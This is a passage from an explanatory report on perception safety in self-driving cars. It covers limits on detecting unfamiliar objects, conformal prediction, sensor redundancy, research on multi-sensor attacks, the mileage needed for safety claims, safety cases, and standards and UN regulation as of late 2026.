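- If they are all buses of 10 to 12 metres, the best monitor rejects that range. It is then wrong about 10% of all vehicles, whereas accepting the range would make it wrong about 50%.

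The training data contain only familiar vehicles, so they are identical in both cases. Any algorithm therefore has to produce the same monitor for both, and more of the same data can't help it distinguish the two cases.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, depending on the family of detectors the algorithm may choose from. For detectors built from fully connected networks, they found detection learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but this offers little reassurance because the number of possible pictures is so large. Even a greyscale picture of two by two pixels has 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible versions.

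They also proved positive results, including for pictures that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style, which matches the experiments. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which roughly allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. This gives a developer limited reassurance, because the amount needed depends on inputs the developer hasn't seen.

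### Conformal prediction and its condition

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming anything about how the classifier works. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The procedure in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) also works for pictures:

1. Set aside 99 labelled pictures that the classifier didn't train on.
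2. Score how badly the correct label fits each one, for example as one minus its probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new picture, return every label whose score is no higher than the limit.

If the limit is 0.9, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.1. The probabilities for the child between the vans are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist". A cautious planner could then prepare for both.

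The proof in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) relies on ranking the new picture and the 99 others by score. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the pictures are equally likely to appear in any order.

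A data void breaks this condition. The classifier gives the mattress the same probabilities as the child, so the mattress gets the same set of labels, both of which are wrong for it. Gradual change in the data can also break the condition. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows coverage falling far below a 90% target as data drift, and describes a modified method that stays close to the target. The modified method helps with gradual change, but a burning vehicle appears suddenly, with no earlier drift to measure.

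The guarantee is also an average over all pictures. If burning vehicles made up 1% of the pictures and the prediction set never contained their correct label, coverage of 90.9% on the rest would still give 90% overall.

Engineers can use the same ranking to set a monitor's threshold for a chosen false alarm rate on familiar pictures. This doesn't guarantee a detection rate for unfamiliar pictures, because engineers have no representative sample of them to rank.

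### What lidar, radar and maps add

Another sensor can help even if it doesn't recognise the object. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and compares the main sensors. The table adds maps to this comparison and applies it to the street scene.

| Source | What it adds when the camera's label is wrong | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Measures that something solid lies on the road, even an unnamed mattress | Can't read a sign; false laser signals can create phantom points |
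| Radar | Measures distance and speed, and works in fog and rain | Resolves less detail than the other sensors |
| Map | Shows that a stop sign should be there | Doesn't show the child, or concrete poured this morning |

In simulated attacks on OpenPilot, emergency braking prevented far more of the accidents caused by false distance estimates when it had independent data.

The benefit of checking one sensor against another depends on the sensors failing independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, they both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if one obstacle in 10,000 lies in smoke too thick for either sensor to see through, they both miss at least one in 10,000, which is at least 100 times as many.

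Software can also give different sensors a shared weakness. Neural networks often find the objects in lidar data too, so lidar perception has its own data voids. Detecting an object with a second sensor isn't enough if the software then mislabels it, as happened in the Tempe crash. A simple rule that brakes for any solid mass of lidar points ahead depends less on training, although it may also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

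Designers also have to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If two sensors each miss 1% of obstacles and raise false alarms 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, a car that brakes when either reports an obstacle misses 0.01% of obstacles but has a false alarm rate of about 2%. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it misses about 2% and has a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Requiring agreement would probably stop a car braking for a projected image of a pedestrian, but the car would also fail to brake for a real pedestrian if one sensor were blinded.

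### Attacks on several sensors at once

Redundant sensors protect against attackers only if the attackers can't mislead all of them at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this by designing an object whose shape affected both the camera image and the lidar measurements, so that software combining the two failed to detect it. They 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors. They also found that the attack worked against other methods of combining the data.

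Khan and colleagues describe later attacks, including objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together, and false lidar signals that stay consistent with the camera image. In a digital simulation, they also coordinated infrared light with false lidar signals to make the system detect an object that wasn't there. This shows that the logic for combining sensors can fail, but not that anyone could carry out the attack on a moving car.

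Most of the 48 studies attacked one type of sensor, and Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the main gaps. The research shows that extra sensors don't make a car immune, but it is too limited to show how much harder they make an attack. Fooling two sensors at once is at least as hard as fooling either one alone.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its cars, and there are reasonable arguments for relying on cameras. Cameras cost less than lidar and radar and provide the detail needed to read signs, lights and gestures. People also drive mainly by sight. A cheap system can go into more cars, which then collect more pictures of rare events. Using a single type of sensor also removes the need for software that settles disagreements between sensors, and Khan and colleagues warn that such software can become a point of failure.

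The main argument against relying on cameras alone is that they can fail together. A low sun can blind several at once, and a network trained without images of overturned lorries may miss one in every view. The cars also need to detect when their view is impaired, and Tesla's software failed to do this in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

A driver who doesn't recognise an object can still usually tell that it is solid and in the way, which weakens the comparison with people. A camera network can learn to estimate distance, but its estimates also depend on training, as OpenPilot's errors of more than 30 metres under attack show. A sensor that measures distance directly therefore seems worth having for unfamiliar obstacles. Without crash rates for cars that differ only in their sensors, it is harder to say whether such a sensor prevents enough crashes to justify its cost.

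### Finding and simulating rare scenes

A monitor that is useless for braking can still help with collecting data. In the base-rate example, a person reviewing random frames would find one unfamiliar frame in every 10,000, while a person reviewing only flagged frames would find one in every 527, which is 19 times faster. A false alarm then takes a few seconds of the reviewer's attention instead of causing an emergency stop.

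In a process developers call mining, software in the cars saves a short recording when, for example, a monitor raises an alarm, two sensors disagree, or the driver brakes when the software wouldn't have. People then label the useful recordings, and engineers retrain the network on them. An earlier review of ImageNet illustrates the searching step on a small scale. It picked out 2,597 doubtful pictures from the 50,000 in the validation set, and Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 of these belonged to no ImageNet class. Those 655 were a quarter of the doubtful pictures but only 1.3% of the validation set.

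Mining can't find objects that no car has encountered, and it tends to miss objects that the monitor misclassifies as familiar with high confidence. Developers can fill some of these gaps with simulation, for example by rendering an overturned bus. The retraining experiment by Alcorn and colleagues suggests that this approach has limits. Training on rendered images of objects in odd poses greatly improved AlexNet's accuracy on those objects but helped much less with new objects of the same classes.

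AlexNet is an old network, and a modern one trained on thousands of objects might generalise better. A developer can check this by testing the retrained network on real recordings of objects absent from both the mined and the simulated data. A test on more simulated scenes would be less convincing, because Keser and colleagues' monitors handled real and artificial scenes so differently.

### What the car does after an alarm

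Müller and Hein list three possible responses to an unfamiliar input: ask a person to intervene, move to a safe state, or give no answer. The third is an option for a photo-sorting program but not for a car moving at 30 mph, which has to do something.

Handing control to the driver takes time. A driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds has travelled more than 33 metres at that speed. The operator in Tempe was looking down when she needed to take over. A robotaxi can request help from a remote employee, but it has to do something safe while it waits.

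Stopping can also be dangerous. Following traffic may hit a car that stops without an obvious reason, and a stopped car can block a fire engine. The Zoox robotaxi that braked in heavy smoke stopped inside an emergency scene. But measures to prevent needless braking can delay braking in a real emergency, as Uber's one-second wait did in Tempe.

With 526 false alarms for every real one, braking at each alarm does more good than harm only if the average benefit of braking at a real alarm is more than 526 times the average harm of braking at a false one. Hard braking on a busy road probably doesn't meet that condition. Easing off the accelerator might, because it does little harm and gives the car more time to collect evidence. The car can then brake harder if the alarm persists or if lidar confirms an obstacle.

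Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but the car has to find a clear place and steer there. If glare has washed out the camera images, a car with lidar and a map may still be able to do this. A car with only cameras has to find the hard shoulder using the same images that caused the alarm.

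## How much evidence a safety claim needs

A developer who has retrained a classifier, added a monitor and fitted a lidar still has to show that the car is safe enough to sell. The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without serious harm, and simple statistics give the length needed.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a car has a probability F of causing a death in each mile, and the miles are independent. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean record of n miles is good evidence that the true rate is below F. The shortest such record satisfies

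(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2016, applies this to American roads. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so n is about 275 million miles without a death. The confidence level is 95%, meaning that a car with a higher death rate than 1.09 would drive that far without a death less than 5% of the time. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

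RAND's test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles. Today's fleets are much larger. Waymo's cars were adding two million miles a week in mid-2025 and would need a little over two and a half years at that rate.

A safety claim needs the least evidence when the record is clean. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for two harder tasks, again at 95% confidence. The figures in the last column assume a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement.

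| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | No failures at all | Rate known to within 20% | Shown to be 20% better than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles | 51 million | 65 million |

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles, which is enough to compare injury rates but not to detect a 20% difference in death rates. Detecting that difference would take 11 billion miles, or more than a century at two million miles a week.

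The human benchmark also changes over time. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers when testing began might not match them at the end. The test miles must also include the same range and frequency of conditions that human drivers meet, according to *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers.

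### Why an update weakens the record

The formula treats every mile as a test of the same car, but the miles before a software update were driven by a somewhat different version of it.

Suppose a company whose cars drive two million miles a week releases new software every four weeks. Each version then drives at most eight million miles before it is replaced. If nobody dies in those miles, the record supports only the claim that the death rate is below about 37 per 100 million miles, which is 34 times the human rate.

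A company shouldn't have to discard all the miles driven before an update that changed only the seat-belt chime, but to count them it has to argue that the change can't have made the driving worse. Waymo's August 2025 update introduced the school-bus fault in cars that already had a long record. The argument is especially hard to make for a retrained classifier, because retraining can change the weights used in every classification. Engineers can replay recorded drives through the new version, but the recordings contain only scenes the fleet has already encountered.

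### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can still use a record of past driving to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, they might sort a million independently chosen scenes into kinds, such as "cyclist at a junction in rain", and find that 400 kinds appear exactly once.

Now remove one scene at random and treat it as the next scene the car will meet. It is new to the remaining 999,999 only if it was the sole example of its kind, and 400 of the million scenes are. The chance that the next scene is of a new kind is therefore about

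400 / 1,000,000 = 0.04%

or one scene in 2,500. This is the Good-Turing estimate, the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of scenes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on breaking the Enigma cipher. If a scene corresponds to one mile, a fleet driving two million miles a week would at first meet about 800 scenes of new kinds each week.

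The estimate's average error, or bias, is small because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). Chance has a larger effect, since a count of 400 would typically vary by about 20 between collections, which would move the estimate by 0.002 percentage points.

The larger problems come from how engineers collect and sort the scenes. Consecutive video frames, for example, aren't independent. A car that passes one overturned lorry might record it in 200 frames, so the lorry wouldn't count as a kind seen once, and the estimate would be too low. Counting separate encounters instead of frames largely avoids this.

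Sorting has no such simple fix. If all vehicles count as one kind, a green school bus lying on its side in fog is nothing new. If every detail counts, each scene is its own kind and the estimate is 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, saw this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 recordings by activity gave 14 kinds, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number to 78. As the number of kinds grew, so did the share of the data in kinds with few examples. With still finer sorting, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. Engineers should therefore decide which details are relevant before they count, because otherwise they can pick the details that give the estimate they want.

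A new kind of scene isn't necessarily dangerous either. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a version of the estimate that counts only "interesting" items. For a car, the interesting items could be the kinds of scene that its software handles badly. If 40 of the 400 kinds were handled badly, about 0.004% of further scenes would be new and handled badly.

### When rare events never run out

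The engineer Philip Koopman has argued that rare events may limit how safe a car can become through road testing and fixing the failures found. Each kind of event may be extremely unlikely, but there may be so many kinds that the car keeps meeting new ones.

In each of two imaginary countries, a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and engineers fix each kind of surprise as soon as a car has met it.

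- In the first country, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles, the cars have met each kind about ten times, so the engineers have almost certainly fixed them all.
- In the second country, there are a million kinds, and each occurs once per trillion miles. After a billion miles, the cars have met about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. The engineers have fixed 0.1% of the kinds, and surprises arrive almost as often as before.

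If one surprise in 100 killed someone, surprises alone would cause about one death per 100 million miles in the second country, close to the rate for human drivers. Fixing the problems found over a billion miles of driving would hardly have lowered the second country's rate.

The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two countries. If we treat each mile as a scene and count only surprises, the first country has almost none that occurred exactly once. The second has about 1,000 in a billion miles, which gives the correct rate of one per million. A developer who finds that most recent surprises are first encounters therefore has good reason to doubt that fixing them one by one will be enough. However, the estimate gives only the total probability of the surprises not yet seen and doesn't identify them.

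### An attacker doesn't draw at random

Both calculations assume that future scenes come from the same source as past ones. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the scene.

A particular pattern of stickers might never appear on a stop sign by accident, so it adds practically nothing to the expected number of failures. But someone who discovers that it fools the classifier can print it and put it on 50 signs, and every car with the same software may then make the same mistake. A hundred million miles driven without an attack would show that attacks had been rare, but not that the software could withstand one.

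Evidence that a classifier resists attacks has to cover the worst input rather than the average one. A certificate covers the worst input for small perturbations. Testing by skilled attackers gives weaker evidence about larger ones.

### What a safety case is

No single number is enough to support a safety claim, so regulators and standards bodies increasingly ask for a safety case. The law firm Sidley Austin describes this in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

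A small part of a safety case, about flooded roads, might look like this:

1. The claim is that the car won't enter water too deep to cross.
2. The argument is that it stops when it recognises deep water and that weather alerts keep it away from roads likely to flood.
3. The evidence is the detection rate on recorded floods at night and in rain, the stopping distance on wet asphalt, and a log of how quickly the alerts arrived.
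4. The assumption is that the recorded floods resemble those in the places where the car will drive.

A data void would appear in the fourth item. If the developer writes that item down, a reviewer can ask whether any of the recordings show brown water on an unlit road. The claim also depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A developer can support a stronger claim by excluding heavy rain from that domain, but only if the car can detect when heavy rain has started.

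A safety case can still be wrong. If nobody thought of burning vehicles, it may contain no claim about them and look complete.

### Standards for unknown conditions and training data

The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit in a brake controller. But a classifier that labels a mattress "pedestrian" may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards like this that arise without a malfunction. It divides driving scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers have to reduce the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

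ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, treats a dataset as something that needs its own safety requirements and checks. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), the specification directly addresses poor generalisation and robustness and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training pictures).

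UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it lists adversarial weaknesses among the problems of neural networks and requires rigorous justification for safety claims. For training data, this means arguing that the images cover the intended conditions, not just reporting how many there are.

Deliberate attacks mostly fall under rules separate from those for safety. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how car makers should analyse cybersecurity threats, and UN Regulation No. 155 requires them to run a cybersecurity management system. This division makes sense for a stolen encryption key but works less well for a classifier, because the safety team may regard a sticker that fools the classifier as the security team's problem, while the security team concentrates on networks and passwords.

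### One failure, rated twice

Pavlitska and colleagues propose doing the safety and security analyses together. The safety analysis rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. The security analysis rates a threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is. The table shows how they treat an object that the network has not learned to recognise.

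| | As a hazard | As a threat |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The car fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions and hits it | Someone deliberately puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car |
| Harm | Fatal injury | High, a crash |
| How likely | Depends on how often the car meets such conditions | Feasibility medium, because the input is rare |
| Response | Reliable detection in varied and unfamiliar scenes | More varied training data and detection of unfamiliar input |

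The feasibility rating shows how easily reasoning about accidents gets mixed up with reasoning about attacks. An object's rarity on the road makes an accident less likely but doesn't make an attack harder. For example, few cars encounter a mattress on the road, but an attacker with a van can put one there.

The researchers also rate an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the network classify the scene as an empty road. As a threat, they rate its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker needs to get close, and its overall risk as high. As a hazard, they give adversarial misclassification the worst rating for driver control, because a fully self-driving car has no driver to take over.

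All these ratings are the researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and some look doubtful. For example, they rate slipping altered pictures into the training data as easy, but the difficulty would depend on how a company collects its pictures. Test results could replace some of the guesses. In the production-car tests, only two of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car hid a sign, and that result would be a reasonable starting point for rating that kind of sticker.

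### The law in October 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted the same requirements under two treaties (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Under the 1958 treaty, countries that apply the rules accept each other's approvals. The 1998 treaty, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks these documents, lists the 1958 treaty version as UN Regulation No. 185.

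The secretary of the responsible working party expects it to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about one month after adoption, but the secretary's date seems more reliable.

The rules require an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible test methods, monitoring after sale and a recorder for safety data. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The draft that Sidley Austin reviewed in March also requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance", but it sets no detection rate.

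**United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and in March no federal regulation yet applied specifically to automated driving systems. NHTSA can order crash reports, investigate and seek recalls. States add their own rules, and some require permits or forbid driverless cars. The American vote for the UN rules doesn't change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country follows its own process and may decline to adopt the text if it notifies the forum.

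Federal rules may follow. In July, the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Two bills in Congress would go further. The SELF DRIVE Act, which would create national standards, passed a committee 12–11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved 62–2 on 22 May, would require a safety case for driverless trucks. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* lists some of what the safety case would have to cover, including a hazard analysis, a cybersecurity plan and the ability to recognise school buses and emergency vehicles.

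In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Regulation 2018/858 governs this process. It incorporates UN regulations as requirements or alternatives (European Commission, 2025). The EU also has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act can shape future vehicle rules, but a car maker doesn't have to comply with it directly to get a vehicle type approved. The article requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and names adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the attacks to guard against. Pavlitska and colleagues treat automated driving as one of the applications covered, which overstates the Act's direct effect. Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts high-risk AI in products under certain older laws, including the vehicle-approval regulation,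 from most of the Act's provisions, including Article 15. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

### Process or measured performance

Critics object that all this asks companies to describe their work more than to prove the result, and the UN rules give them some grounds. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Even the comparison with a careful human driver is open to interpretation. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply it, with no single method presumed better. Two companies could meet the requirement using different benchmarks, and a buyer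 couldn't tell which car was safer.

The mileage calculation is part of the reply, because proving a low death rate before sale would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving in cars that manufacturers may not yet sell. A fixed test would be quicker, but developers would train for it, and it would cover only the conditions its designers had thought of. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives, for example from pilot projects. The monitoring requirement in the UN rules follows similar reasoning. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026) supports the draft and describes its requirements as performance-based rather than prescriptive, because they state what the car must achieve and let the manufacturer choose the method.

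The reply is convincing for deaths but much less so for failures common enough to measure. A regulator could set a minimum detection rate for stopped school buses, or publish how a classifier performs on a fixed set of altered signs, without waiting for a billion miles of driving. It could also require companies to report the mileage of each software version and the number of new kinds of scene encountered each month. These figures would not prove that a car is safe, but they would make a safety case easier to check and to compare with a competitor's.

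The details are still open. The working group is due to discuss safety cases, ISO 21448's approach, end-to-end systems and the comparison with a careful driver at its next session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' copy of the agenda.
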